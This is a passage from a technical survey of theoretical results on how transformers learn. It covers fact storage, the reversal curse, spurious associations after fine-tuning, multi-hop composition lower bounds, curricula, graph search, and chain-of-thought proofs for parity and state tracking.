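The condition also shows that compact storage requires more training prompts. Suppose that V is 10,000, L is 100 and m equals d². An MLP can store all the labels only if md is at least about V, so the smallest possible network has d ≈ 22 and m ≈ 464. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it needs about 215,000 prompts. Doubling d to 43 gives the network eight times as many parameters and lowers the number to about 54,000. This is less than the V log V, or about 92,000, random prompts needed to see every informative token at least once, so that requirement becomes the limit.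 With a small dimension, the embeddings overlap more, which saves parameters but makes it harder to detect which position matters.

For short prompts there is no such conflict, and the smallest network can learn from close to the minimum number of prompts. Vural and colleagues compare this with the common practice of training language models mostly on shorter texts and extending them to very long ones at the end.

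In experiments with the three steps, the measured growth rates were close to the predictions. For a model without an MLP and with prompt length close to the vocabulary size V, the theory predicts that the number of parameters needed grows as V² when the number of prompts N is about V log V. The measured exponent was 2.02. With V^1.5 prompts, it fell to 1.42, while the prediction was about 1.3. However, these networks reached only 10 to 15 percent accuracy, so the figures show how the requirements grow, not whether such networks recall facts reliably. When Vural and colleagues trained with Adam for 16 passes over the data, the networks needed fewer parameters than after a single pass. More data and shorter prompts still helped, but the exponents changed during training.

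The lower bound is much weaker than the condition for success. It applies to methods whose only information about the data is noisy versions of the untrained attention layer's outputs and their pairwise products. Such methods fail if N is below roughly V · min(1, L/d²). Vural and colleagues take this as evidence that the trade-off between dimension and data is not specific to their three steps. But this threshold never exceeds V, and in the example above it is only about 2,200 prompts. The bound therefore does not rule out a better method that learns from long prompts with far less data than the three steps need.

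### The reversal curse

Language models that learn "Tom is the parent of John" in training often cannot answer who John's parent is, even when they have learned the original statement perfectly. This failure is called the reversal curse. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) derives it from gradient descent on a one-layer transformer.

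Their sentences have three tokens, such as "A → B" or "B ← A", where the two arrows stand for opposite relations. For some pairs, the training data contain both sentences, which could teach a model that the arrows are opposites. For other pairs they contain only one, and the test asks for the other. In this model, a matrix Y determines the prediction after "A →":

p(x | A →) = exp(Y(A, x)) / Σ exp(Y(A, x′))

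where the sum runs over all M tokens x′ in the vocabulary. Training on "A → B" raises Y(A, B) and lowers the other entries in the row for A. The reverse question starts with B, so its answer depends on the row for B. If B has never been the first token of a training sentence, this row is still zero and every token has a probability of 1/M. Zhu and colleagues prove that the probability of the trained sentence goes to 1 while that of its reverse never rises above 1/M.

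This failure is almost inevitable in the theorem's model. The last token of the prompt, here the arrow, does not attend to itself, so the model's prediction can depend only on A. The model therefore cannot learn that the two arrows are opposites.

Full transformers, which can use the arrow, provide better evidence. Zhu and colleagues trained a 24-layer model on 140 pairs in both directions and 60 pairs in one direction. It learned the training sentences almost perfectly but did no better than chance on the 60 reversed ones. As predicted, the trained model's scores were high from A to B and near zero from B to A. The reversal curse did not appear when the fact was in the prompt instead of the weights.

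A loss function that treated both directions alike would avoid the problem, but it would also teach the model that "John is tall" implies "tall is John". Zhu and colleagues conclude that a model may need to see B after A in training before it can predict B from A. Adding reversed sentences to the training data supplies such examples. The same argument applies to two facts learned separately. After training on "A → B" and "B → C", the one-layer model gives C a probability of at most 1/M when asked what A leads to indirectly, because no training sentence links A to C.

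### New facts and unfounded conclusions

In other cases, models do draw conclusions from facts learned separately. For example, a model fine-tuned on facts about invented people may learn that Alice lives in Paris and speaks French, and that Raul lives in Paris. It may then answer that Raul speaks French. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, argue that the same mechanism leads to false conclusions. If the model learns that Alice lives in Paris and writes code in Java, it may conclude that Raul writes code in Java too.

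Huang and colleagues tested five language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each dataset paired five facts with five supposed consequences. Training included the fact for every person but the consequence for only a fifth of them. For the other people, they ranked the expected consequence among all ten answers, with 0 as the best rank. The average rank was between 0 and 0.13 for real pairs of cities and languages, and between 0.15 and 4.55 for arbitrary pairs, such as professions and colours.

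A model that knew only that the answer should be a colour, and guessed among the five, would have an average rank of 2. Models beat this in 17 of the 20 combinations of a model and an arbitrary pairing. The worst result, 4.55, came from a model that had to learn deliberately wrong languages for real cities, and is no better than guessing randomly among all ten answers. Models therefore often learn baseless associations from a few examples, but less reliably than associations that fit what they already know.

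### How merging two matrices changes the result

Huang and colleagues explain this behaviour with a one-layer model much like that of Nichani and colleagues. Theorists often simplify such models by replacing a head's value and output matrices with their product. If the head is large enough, both versions can make exactly the same predictions, but gradient descent leads to different weights in each.

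With a merged matrix, training tends towards the solution with the smallest sum of squared entries. With separate matrices, it favours a small nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. This norm is lower when the rows of the matrix resemble one another. A simplified example has one row for "Paris", one for "French", and columns for Alice and Raul:

| | Alice | Raul |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 |
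| French | 1 | x |

Training fixes three of the entries, and x is free because no training example covers Raul's language. The sum of squares is 3 + x², which is smallest at x = 0, so the merged model learns nothing about Raul's language. The nuclear norm of a two-by-two matrix is √(S + 2|D|), where S is the sum of squares and D is the determinant. It is √5 (about 2.24) at x = 0 and reaches its minimum of 2 at x = 1, where both rows are the same. The separate matrices therefore link Raul to French as strongly as they link Alice to French.

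Huang and colleagues prove the general version with the attention weights held fixed. Let m_train be the number of people per city whose language appears in training, and m_test the number whose language does not. In the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, the right language for a test person scores higher than any wrong answer by at least

min(√(m_train/m_test), 1)

With the merged matrix, the correct language's lead over other languages is exactly zero. With separate matrices, if the training data state the language of one person in five, the ratio is 1/4 and the lead is at least 0.5, compared with at least 1 on the training questions. A few examples are therefore enough to create the association. The mathematics is the same for languages and for Java because it does not represent whether one fact causes the other.

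In an experiment with 80 people and 20 pairs of facts and consequences, the model with separate matrices and the merged model both reached zero training loss, but only the model with separate matrices also reached zero test loss. A further theorem shows that training the attention weights does not help the merged model. If the weights start out symmetric, as the theorem assumes, the merged model's test loss never falls below the logarithm of the number of possible consequences, which is log 20, or 3.0, in this experiment.

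For separate matrices, Huang and colleagues prove only that training approaches a solution that meets the necessary conditions for the smallest nuclear norm. They conjecture that training reaches the minimum, and they leave open what happens when the attention weights are trained at the same time.

They advise caution about merging the two matrices, as Nichani and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues had done, and as Li and colleagues later did in their analysis of Muon. The reversal curse probably does not depend on merging. In the reversal task, B never appears in a training prompt, so its part of the value matrix gets no gradient whether or not the matrices are merged. The 24-layer transformer, whose matrices were not merged, also showed the reversal curse. The slower learning of subjects also appeared in the Pythia model. But merging may be the cause when a merged model fails to draw a conclusion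 about something it has seen in other prompts. For example, Raul appears in prompts about where he lives, so training adjusts his part of the value matrix, yet the merged model fails to infer his language.

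## Proofs about multi-step tasks learned without written steps

Some questions take several lookups in a row. If the training data contain only such questions and their final answers, the model has to discover every intermediate lookup without help. Wang and colleagues prove that the exponential lower bound mentioned earlier applies to such data. They also prove that adding easier questions removes the obstacle.

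### The k-fold composition task

Their task alternates between facts in the weights and facts in the prompt. In their everyday example, the prompt contains the facts that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, followed by a question about what day John plays. The fact that quarterbacks play football is not in the prompt, so it has to come from the weights.

The abstract version has N elements. The prompt contains k tables, σ₁ to σₖ, each of which is a permutation, meaning that it sends every element to a different one. These tables are random and change with every prompt. Between them come k hidden permutations, π₁ to πₖ, which never appear in any prompt and always stay the same. For a starting element x, the answer is

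f(x) = σₖ(πₖ(… σ₂(π₂(σ₁(π₁(x)))) …))

Each hop is a lookup in a hidden permutation followed by a lookup in the prompt. To learn the task, the model must infer the hidden permutations from prompts, starting elements and answers. In the version used for the training theorems, a question can start at any table, and after the last table it continues with the first.

### Four hops in three layers

The doubling method described earlier lets a transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers do this task exactly if k is a power of two. The transformer has one attention head per layer and no MLPs, and every position can attend to all the others, including later ones. Suppose that there are five elements, a to e, and four tables, and that the question starts from a. These are the links that matter:

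| Hop | Hidden permutation | Table in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a → d | d → b |
| 2 | b → a | a → c |
| 3 | c → e | e → d |
| 4 | d → b | b → e |

The answer is e. The prompt has 20 positions, one for each row of each table. All of them work in parallel, but only four affect this answer:

| Layer | Position | Attends to | Result it copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Table 1, row a | Table 1, row d | b (hop 1) |
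| 1 | Table 2, row b | Table 2, row a | c (hop 2) |
| 1 | Table 3, row c | Table 3, row e | d (hop 3) |
| 1 | Table 4, row d | Table 4, row b | e (hop 4) |
| 2 | Table 1, row a | Table 2, row b | c (hops 1 and 2) |
| 2 | Table 3, row c | Table 4, row d | e (hops 3 and 4) |
| 3 | Table 1, row a | Table 3, row c | e (hops 1 to 4) |

Only the first layer's attention weights depend on the hidden permutations. In the second layer, each position takes its latest result and looks up that row in the table one place ahead. In the third layer, it does the same with the table two places ahead.

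### Learning from averages

To prove that training cannot find these weights, theorists need a simple description of what gradient descent can learn from data. They often use the statistical query model, which Michael Kearns introduced in 1993. A statistical query learner chooses a function of an example and its answer and receives the average of that function over all the data, to within some tolerance τ, but never sees individual examples.

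Gradient descent is similar because a gradient is also an average over examples. In Wang and colleagues' setting, only one part of the gradient depends on the hidden permutations. This part is the average, over all prompts, of how the right answer's score changes with the weights. A training set of n examples estimates such an average with an error of about 1/√n, so a tolerance of 0.01 corresponds to about 10,000 examples.

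A gradient can guide learning only if it would be different for a different target. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) proves that the variance of the gradient across a collection of H uncorrelated target functions is at most G²/H, where G measures how strongly the model's output depends on its weights. With a billion possible targets, the gradient typically differs from its average by no more than about G/32,000. The bound holds for every architecture, so a deeper or wider network does not help. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) proves a similar bound for functions that are almost independent.

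### Why a nearly right guess looks wrong

The k-fold task has this problem because one wrong hidden permutation can spoil the whole answer. Suppose a learner guesses all k hidden permutations, and its guess for πᵢ is right about mᵢ of the N elements. A random answer is right with probability 1/N. Wang and colleagues' calculation shows that the guess beats this rate by

(1 − 1/N) · Π (mᵢ − 1)/(N − 1)

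where the product runs over all k hidden permutations. A random permutation agrees with the true one on one element on average. If mᵢ is 1 for even a single permutation, the whole product is zero. A learner that had 15 of 16 hidden permutations exactly right could therefore still do no better than chance, and its accuracy would give no sign that it was close.

The signal is also weak if the guess is partly right about every permutation. Suppose N is 10 and the guess is correct on five elements of each permutation. With four hops, its accuracy is 3.5 percentage points above the chance rate of 10 percent, and about 70 examples are enough to reduce the sampling noise to the size of this lead. With 16 hops, the lead is about 0.0002 percentage points, and reducing the noise to that size takes about 20 billion examples.

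Wang and colleagues prove that any statistical query learner for this task needs either at least N^Ω(k) queries or a tolerance of at most N^−Ω(k), where Ω(k) is an exponent that grows at least in proportion to k. A learner that runs in polynomial time needs N^Ω(k) training examples. With unlimited computing time, Nk examples, up to logarithmic factors, would be enough to identify the hidden permutations, which is far fewer. For ten elements and 16 hops, Nk is 160.

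The proof builds a very large family of hidden permutations whose answers are almost uncorrelated, so most of the averages a learner can ask for are close to zero for nearly every member of the family. If the learner receives zero whenever the true average is within the tolerance τ of zero, each query rules out only about 1/τ² members. The result describes growth for large N and k. For N = 5, the size used in two of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the constants in the proof are too loose to exclude anything.

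### Which learners the bound covers

The bound applies to gradient descent only by analogy, because the statistical query model allows worst-case errors within the tolerance, while the errors in a real gradient are random. Wang and colleagues therefore call the connection heuristic.

Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, show that whether the analogy is exact depends on the batch size and the precision of the gradients. Suppose the computer rounds gradient entries, which lie between −1 and 1, to about 0.001. With batches of fewer than about 128 examples, gradient descent on a suitable network can imitate any learning algorithm that uses individual examples. With batches much larger than a million times the logarithm of the input size, gradient descent is no more powerful than a statistical query learner. Its power between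 these two sizes is not fully known.

The ability to imitate other algorithms matters because the bound does not apply to some of them. For parity, a standard example of a hard task for statistical query learners, Gaussian elimination finds the relevant bits from a number of examples proportional to the input length. But networks that imitate such algorithms need specially designed connections and starting weights. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, call these networks contrived, so they are poor evidence that an ordinary transformer could imitate the same algorithms.

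Another limit is that the bound applies to a whole class of targets, not to each one. For every learner, some choice of hidden permutations is hard, but a learner with the right permutations built in would succeed at once. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) points out that most hardness proofs for composition have this form, although in practice even one fixed composition is hard to learn. Shoshani and Shamir prove that fixed parities are hard to learn for a network with one hidden layer and ordinary random starting weights. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically* leaves open whether a similar proof is possible for composing facts stored in the weights.

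A task can be hard to learn even if training does not get trapped in a bad solution. In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) study tree tensor networks, a simplified kind of network that can represent hard targets such as parity. They prove that every local minimum with the smallest possible weights is a global minimum. The difficulty can instead come from saddle points, where the loss is almost flat and gradient descent takes a very long time to find a way down. The model might seem to learn nothing during this plateau.

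The lower bound for the k-fold task also assumes that every training question has the full k hops. The easiest way to avoid this bound is to change the training data.

### Easy questions first

For a single hop, the formula above puts accuracy (m₁ − 1)/N above chance. Each additional element the learner gets right raises its accuracy by 1/N, or 10 percentage points for N = 10, so the gradient has a clear direction.

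Wang and colleagues use this in a curriculum, a training order that starts with easy questions. They train the transformer on one-hop questions, then two-hop, then four-hop, and so on up to k. The attention matrices start at zero. In each stage, they take one gradient step on these matrices and one on the readout, the layer that produces the answer.

The first stage finds the hidden permutations. For one-hop questions that start from row a of table 1 in the four-hop example, attention is uniform at first, and the gradient step increases attention to positions that contain the right answer. Each table contains this answer exactly once. In table 1 it is always in row d, because the hidden permutation sends a to d. In the other tables its row changes from prompt to prompt, so their contributions to the gradient average out. One large step therefore links row a to row d, and the same happens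 for every other row.

In the second stage, the first layer already supplies every one-hop result. If a two-hop question starts at row a and the first hop gives b, the right answer is always the result at row b of table 2. The gradient step links the one-hop result to that position in the same way. Each later stage adds one layer and doubles the number of hops.

The theorem requires a number of training examples proportional to k⁴N⁶, up to logarithmic factors. Doubling the number of hops multiplies this number by about 16, whereas under the lower bound it would multiply the exponent. For five elements and 16 hops, k⁴N⁶ is still about a billion, so the theorem is more useful for showing how the data requirement grows than for estimating how much data a model needs. In an experiment of this size, a five-layer transformer learned each number of hops in its intended training stage and ended with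 zero loss on 16-hop questions.

### Mixing easy and hard questions

Developers usually train language models on a mixture of easy and hard data, and sorting it by difficulty would be laborious. Wang and colleagues prove that training on such a mixture also works for their task. The loss is the sum of the losses for 1, 2, 4, …, k hops, and the required number of examples grows in the same way as before.

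The order in which the layers learn comes from the network itself. Before the first layer has learned anything, it attends uniformly and gives every position the same result. The second layer then cannot distinguish the positions, and with unlimited data its gradient would be exactly zero. The first gradient step therefore trains only the first layer, the next step trains the second, and so on. With finite data the later layers change slightly, but the proof shows that these changes stay small enough for the argument to hold.

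The theorem makes the problem easier by fixing the value matrices in the right form. It also gives each number of hops its own readout from its own layer, so training does not have to determine what each layer should do. Wang and colleagues show that value matrices starting at zero would have no gradient on these data, so learning them would need a different starting point or different data. The theorem also weights all numbers of hops equally and does not establish how small the share of easy questions can be.

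Wang and colleagues ran a further experiment without most of these simplifications. They trained a standard transformer, with learned embeddings, MLPs and the Adam optimiser, on 100,000 questions with one, two or four hops. It learned the four-hop task, while the same kind of model trained only on four-hop questions did not. This is good evidence that the easier questions help an ordinary transformer learn the harder ones, though the experiment only tested up to four hops.

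Mixing tasks does not always replace an ordered curriculum. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) trains small transformers on sequences that follow several different recurrence rules. When parts of the input were hidden, training on two rules together failed, but introducing them one after the other worked. With this rule-by-rule curriculum, two-layer models learned up to five rules and four-layer models up to ten. Mixing may work better for two-hop questions because each contains a one-hop question, whereas one recurrence rule is not part of another. In reinforcement learning, *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) finds that mixed data lead to long plateaus if the data contain large jumps in difficulty.

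Two other remedies use intermediate steps during training. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) analyzes a learner that creates its own curriculum of shorter problems. The learner has access to correct intermediate steps, and the number of examples it needs grows more slowly than any power of the problem's length. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* studies training that starts with written steps and removes them in log₂ k stages. The paper proves that a transformer trained this way can learn parity from polynomially many examples and then answer in a single pass.

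### Graph search with every step given

Training can also supply the right result for each part of a problem. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues compared this with training on final answers in an image task. Each example contained k pictures of a line, and the answer depended on whether the number of lines sloping one way was odd or even. One network was trained only on this answer, while another was also trained on the slope of each line. As k grew, the network trained only on final answers stopped making progress, although it had eight times as many training steps as the other.

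*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves that a transformer can learn a multi-step search when the training data show every step. The prompt lists the edges of a directed graph, a starting node and a target. The model writes a depth-first search, which moves to an unvisited neighbour if there is one and otherwise goes back to the node it came from. For a search from 1 to 4 with edges 1→2, 1→3 and 3→4, a valid trace is 1, 2, 1, 3, 4. Since the model can reread this trace, each prediction covers only one move, and the lower bound for final answers does not apply.

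The transformer has two attention layers. The first acts as a previous-token head, so the position of an edge's end node also contains its start node. The second has two heads. The forward head adds a score c₁ to every node that an edge from the current node leads to, and subtracts the same amount from nodes already in the trace. The backtracking head gives a smaller score c₂ to the node from which the search first reached the current node. In the example, node 2 has no outgoing edges, so when the search is there, only node 1 has a positive score. After the search returns to node 1, node 2's scores cancel and node 3 has the highest score.

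For the training theorem, Ma and Sojoudi fix the first layer and train only the attention matrices of the second. The training graphs all have the same shape, a short chain leading to a node with K dead-end neighbours, and they include every possible labelling of the nodes. This symmetry reduces the trainable matrices to eight numbers, much like the reduced models of the induction head. Under gradient flow from suitable small starting weights, the loss goes to zero on every graph with the same number of nodes, N, as the training graphs, including graphs with cycles. It falls at least as fast as t^(−(N−1)/N), where t is the training time. For 16 nodes, training ten times as long reduces this bound by a factor of almost nine.

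The forward head's scores grow about twice as fast as the backtracking head's, so the model comes to prefer new nodes. Experiments with 16 nodes closely matched the predicted growth rates. Ma and Sojoudi tested the model on 64,325 search states from 300 random graphs. It soon chose a valid move in almost all of them, but took about 500 times as long to get the remaining states right. In those states, the current node also had an edge back to the node before it, so both heads added to the score for going back.

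A separate theorem shows that a transformer with k ≥ 3 layers can look ahead 1 + 2^(k−3) steps before each move and choose a neighbour from which the target is within reach. The range is 2 steps for three layers and 9 for six, because each further layer doubles the distance over which the model combines edges. Ma and Sojoudi construct these weights by hand, and their training theorem covers only the two-layer model without look-ahead. Looking ahead does not guarantee a shorter search, since the target may be beyond the model's range for most of the way.

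## Proofs that written reasoning steps make hard tasks learnable

Graph search is one of several tasks that a transformer provably learns if the training data contain the intermediate steps. Theorists have studied parity most closely. The input is a string of d bits, and the question is whether the number of 1s among k of them is odd. The k positions are the same in every example, but the model has to find them. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) proves that gradient-based training has difficulty when the data contain only the final answers, and that a single update can be enough when they include the steps.

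### Why final answers give no direction

If +1 stands for the bit 0 and −1 for the bit 1, the parity of several bits is their product, which is −1 when the number of 1s is odd. Suppose the input has eight bits and the hidden ones are bits 2, 3, 5 and 8, so the answer is y = x₂x₃x₅x₈. A learner that has found three of the four and answers x₂x₃x₅ is right only when x₈ is +1, which is half the time. A nearly correct guess of the hidden bits therefore does no better than chance, as in the k-fold composition task.

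Any two different parities disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so the bound of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues on uncorrelated targets applies. If the target is the parity of 32 unknown bits out of 64, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible targets. The part of the gradient that depends on which target is correct is then typically less than a billionth of G, which measures how strongly the model's output depends on its weights.

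That bound assumes unlimited data. Kim and Suzuki extend it to finite training sets, for k proportional to d. In a set of n examples, two parities have a chance correlation of about 1/√n, so the gradient contains a little more information and the guarantee is weaker. For example, with d¹⁵ examples and gradient errors of about d^(−2.5), a learner needs more than about d updates to do noticeably better than always answering 0. If the number of examples is exponential in d, no polynomial number of updates is enough. Like the statistical query model, both results allow the gradient errors to be worst-case.

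For a fixed small k, the task is learnable but can take many training steps. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) reports a conjecture that ordinary fully connected networks need at least on the order of d^(k−1) gradient steps. Other researchers have proved this under specific assumptions, such as noisy gradients. For 64 bits (d = 64), this is about 262,000 steps when k is 4 and 4.4 trillion when k is 8.

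### A tree of two-bit parities

Kim and Suzuki split the problem into a binary tree. The first steps multiply pairs of hidden bits, the next steps multiply pairs of those results, and the last step gives the answer. For k hidden bits this takes k − 1 steps.

For the input 0 1 0 0 1 0 1 1, the hidden bits 2, 3, 5 and 8 are 1, 0, 1 and 1, or −1, +1, −1 and −1 in the new notation. The model writes three further values after the eight inputs:

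| Step | Values it combines | Their average | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₉ = x₂x₃ | −1 and +1 | 0 | −1 |
| x₁₀ = x₅x₈ | −1 and −1 | −1 | +1 |
| x₁₁ = x₉x₁₀ | −1 and +1 | 0 | −1 |

The last value is −1, so the number of 1s is odd. The model is a one-layer transformer with a single head, whose attention depends only on positions. If the head divides its attention equally between the right two values, it outputs their average. The MLP then applies a fixed function that turns 0 into −1 and both +1 and −1 into +1, which gives the product of the two values. The model therefore only has to learn which two positions to attend to at each step.

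### One update with correct earlier steps

In the first version of training, called teacher forcing, every step receives the correct values of all earlier steps as input, even if the model would have got them wrong. The loss is the squared error summed over all steps.

At the start, all attention weights are zero, so position 9 reads x̄, the average of the eight input bits. Near zero, the MLP's function is roughly −1 + cx̄² for some constant c, and its slope is 2cx̄. By the chain rule, the first update changes the attention from position 9 to bit j in proportion to the average of

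x₉ · xⱼ · x̄

over the training examples, apart from terms that are the same for every j or much smaller. For j = 2, the product x₉x₂ equals x₃, because x₂ appears twice and cancels. The average of x₃x̄ is 1/8, since x₃ makes up an eighth of x̄. For j = 3 the result is also 1/8. For every other bit it is zero. At position 11, the same calculation gives 1/10 for x₉ and x₁₀ and zero for everything else, because teacher forcing has already put the correct x₉ and x₁₀ among the ten earlier values.

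If the model had to produce y in one step, the corresponding average for j = 2 would be the average of x₃x₅x₈x̄, which is zero. The average is also zero for every other bit, so the first update would not favour any bit.

With d input bits, the signal in this average is about 1/d. The proof shows that the sampling noise from n examples is at most about 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, so slightly more than d² examples are enough to tell the right positions from the wrong ones. Kim and Suzuki prove that with n of order d^(2+ε), for any ε > 0, the model learns every step in one large update. At test time it writes the whole chain without help, and its error goes to zero as d grows.

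The theorem applies only when d is very large. Ignoring constants, the update raises the right attention scores by about d^(ε/16), which is only 1.3 for d = 64 and ε = 1. In their experiments, Kim and Suzuki instead used much smaller updates and made 350 passes over 100,000 strings of 64 bits.

### Learning from the model's own steps

Training is also harder when a model has to use its own earlier steps. While x₉ and x₁₀ are wrong, the model has no useful values to combine into x₁₁, and errors in early steps distort the gradients for later ones.

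Kim and Suzuki make three changes to prevent this. They let each step attend only to lower levels of the tree, so an error passes through at most log₂ k levels. After each update, they round the weights to whole numbers. They also add a filter that blocks untrained steps. An untrained step averages many bits, so it gets a value near 0 and outputs about −1 on almost every input. To detect such steps, the model also processes random unlabeled strings. If a step outputs nearly −1 on all of them, the filter sets the outputs of the next level to zero.

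For k = 4, the first update teaches the model to compute x₉ and x₁₀, while the filter keeps x₁₁ at zero. By the second update, x₉ and x₁₀ are accurate, so the calculation for x₁₁ is almost the same as with teacher forcing. In general, each update teaches one level of the tree, so the model learns the task in log₂ k updates, which is five for 32 hidden bits.

In the experiments with 32 hidden bits, the model trained only on final answers learned nothing. A model trained on all the steps, but without teacher forcing or the filter, considerably reduced its errors on the steps, but its final answers never beat chance and training eventually became unstable. Models trained with either teacher forcing or the filter solved the task, and with the filter the loss dropped level by level. In this setting, training therefore needed both correct labels for every step and a way to keep early errors from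 spoiling later steps.

### Fewer examples and sharper attention

Kim and Suzuki bound the number of gradient updates, while *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proves a lower bound on the number of training examples. Without written steps, a one-layer transformer can represent the parity of k hidden bits out of n, but needs a number of examples exponential in k to learn it. The proof assumes that training passes over the data a fixed number of times and uses fewer than about nk bits of memory, which is too little to keep the information about past examples needed to work out the hidden positions.

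With written steps, about n examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors. The chain is a running tally that adds one hidden bit at a time, so the example above becomes 1, 1, 0, 1. Given the current tally, the next one depends on a single input bit, the next hidden bit. It equals that bit if the current tally is 0 and is the opposite if the tally is 1. Training first makes the MLP sensitive to this bit, then concentrates attention on it, and finally teaches the MLP the correct output. By the end, nearly all of the attention at each step is on the hidden bit for that step.

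The theorems require the number of hidden bits, k, to lie between n/log⁵(n/δ) and n/log⁴(n/δ), where n is the number of input bits and δ is the allowed probability of failure. For a million input bits and δ = 0.1, k can be at most 14. Wen and colleagues' experiments use much shorter strings. With 100 input bits and one pass over the data, a small transformer trained without reasoning steps failed to learn the task from ten million examples when there were four or more hidden bits. With steps, it learned every case from 20 to 100 hidden bits, and the number of examples it needed grew roughly in proportion to k.

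Repeated passes over the same data weaken the contrast between training with and without written steps. Wen and colleagues trained transformers on 10,000 strings of 20 bits, where the answer depended on six hidden bits. Most of the transformers trained without steps eventually learned the task, but they had up to 1,000 passes over the data, while a model trained with steps needed five. The lower bound does not cover so many passes. One larger transformer succeeded with 50,000 examples and failed with a million. During the long plateau before success, the attention heads slowly concentrated on fewer positions, and accuracy jumped once all of them had done so.

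Wen and colleagues also looked for this effect in the language model Qwen2-7B, using school mathematics problems. Its attention was more concentrated when the text included worked solutions than when it gave only the answers. However, their measure takes each head's most concentrated position in the text, so a longer text can score better because it has more positions. Their comparison with Qwen2-Math-7B, a version trained further on mathematics, avoids this problem because both models were given the same solutions. Qwen2-Math-7B's attention was more concentrated, though its extra training differed in more than the presence of written steps.

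*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) studies the parity of all the bits in a string, so the model doesn't have to find which bits matter. Its upper bound on the error grows linearly with the length of the string if the model writes steps, and exponentially if it doesn't. Because the exponential bound is only an upper bound, it does not prove that a model without steps must fail.

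### Longer chains than those in training

Parity is a task that a fixed-depth transformer can in principle solve without writing anything. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, prove a training result for state tracking, some versions of which are believed to need written steps. The prompt lists a chain of actions and a starting value, such as

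x₁ = x₀ + 2, x₂ = x₁ + 3, x₀ = 1

where the values are the numbers 0 to 5 and 6 counts as 0 again. The model writes x₁ = 3 and then x₂ = 0. To write the second step, it has to attend to two clauses, x₂ = x₁ + 3 and x₁ = 3, and combine the action in one with the value in the other. Both clauses contain x₁, so attention can find them by matching the variable's name.

Huang and colleagues use a one-layer transformer without position vectors. They first train the MLP on one-step chains, which have no irrelevant clauses, then freeze it and train the attention on two-step chains. The MLP has to learn the effect of each action from the data, unlike in Kim and Suzuki's model.

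How far the trained model can go beyond two steps depends on the algebra of the actions. The actions are "simply transitive" if exactly one of them leads from any given value to any other, as with the additions above. In this case, the model handles chains of up to about d^c steps, where d is the vocabulary size and c is a constant between 0 and 1. In the other case, the actions are all the permutations of n values, and more than one can lead from one value to another. For example, 24 of the 120 ways to shuffle five cups move the first cup to third place. For permutations, Huang and colleagues prove only that the model can handle chains a constant factor longer than those in training.

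The difference is how sharply attention concentrates. Suppose each of the two relevant clauses gets 1,000 times the attention of an irrelevant one. In the last step of a two-step chain, the irrelevant clauses together get 0.1 percent of the attention. In the last step of a 160-step chain, the 318 irrelevant clauses together get 14 percent. If the ratio were only 10, these shares would be 9 and 94 percent.

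Huang and colleagues attribute the weaker concentration of attention for permutations to distractors, which are irrelevant clauses whose action happens to give the right next value. Attending to a distractor does no harm in training, so the loss can reach nearly zero before attention is sharp. But with n values, a random action gives the right value with probability 1/n for both permutations and additions. In their experiments this is 1/5 for permutations and 1/6 for additions, so distractors alone can hardly explain the large gap. In the proof, the MLP also learns to weight the action and the current value equally for additions but unequally for permutations, and the unequal weights make it harder to keep attention balanced between the two clauses.

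On permutation tasks, self-training can teach a model to solve longer chains. A model that has learned chains of length L can also solve chains of length 2L, so it writes out the steps for these and trains on its own output. The longer chains contain more irrelevant clauses, and training on them sharpens the model's attention, which lets it solve chains of length 4L. After about log d rounds, the model can solve chains as long as the supply of variable names allows. Correct steps have to be supplied only for the shortest chains.

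In their experiments, Huang and colleagues trained transformers on five-step chains and had them write every step themselves at test time. The models trained on additions were almost perfect on chains of up to 160 steps. The models trained on permutations did well only on chains moderately longer than five steps, but they matched the addition models after three rounds of self-training on chains of 10, 20 and 40 steps. Attention still focused on the right clauses when the actions appeared in shuffled order.

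Huang and colleagues describe their result for permutations of five or more values as the first proof that gradient descent can learn a task that, assuming TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, needs written steps. However, their network is large for the problem, with more embedding dimensions than the longest chain has steps.

### When longer chains go wrong

A model can also learn each training step well and still fail when it continues. *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026) studies this in a simplified attention model with one trainable matrix. The prompt contains examples of a linear relationship with D unknown coefficients. The correct steps are gradient descent's successive estimates of these coefficients, starting from zero. The training data include K of these steps for each of M problems.

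Whether the model learns the exact update depends on φ = M(K − 1)/D, where M is the number of training problems, K is the number of steps shown per problem and D is the number of coefficients. The first step doesn't count, because an update from zero gives no information about how the next estimate should depend on the current one. If each prompt has α examples per coefficient, the model learns the exact update when φ is above both 1 and 1/α, in the limit of large D. It can then continue correctly well beyond K steps. With 96 coefficients, two steps per problem and twice as many examples as coefficients, learning the update takes more than 96 training problems. With five steps per problem, about 24 are enough. If each prompt has only 60 examples, the threshold with two steps rises to about 154 problems.

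Below the threshold, the outcome depends on the length of the prompt. If α is above 1, the model learns to correct its estimate in only some directions. Errors in the other directions add up, and the squared error grows with the square of the number of steps. With short prompts, the model can instead magnify its own errors at every step, so they grow exponentially. More training steps can then make long chains worse before making them stable. Takanami and Pehlevan saw the same patterns in models with softmax attention and several heads.

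### Climbing a tree and coming back

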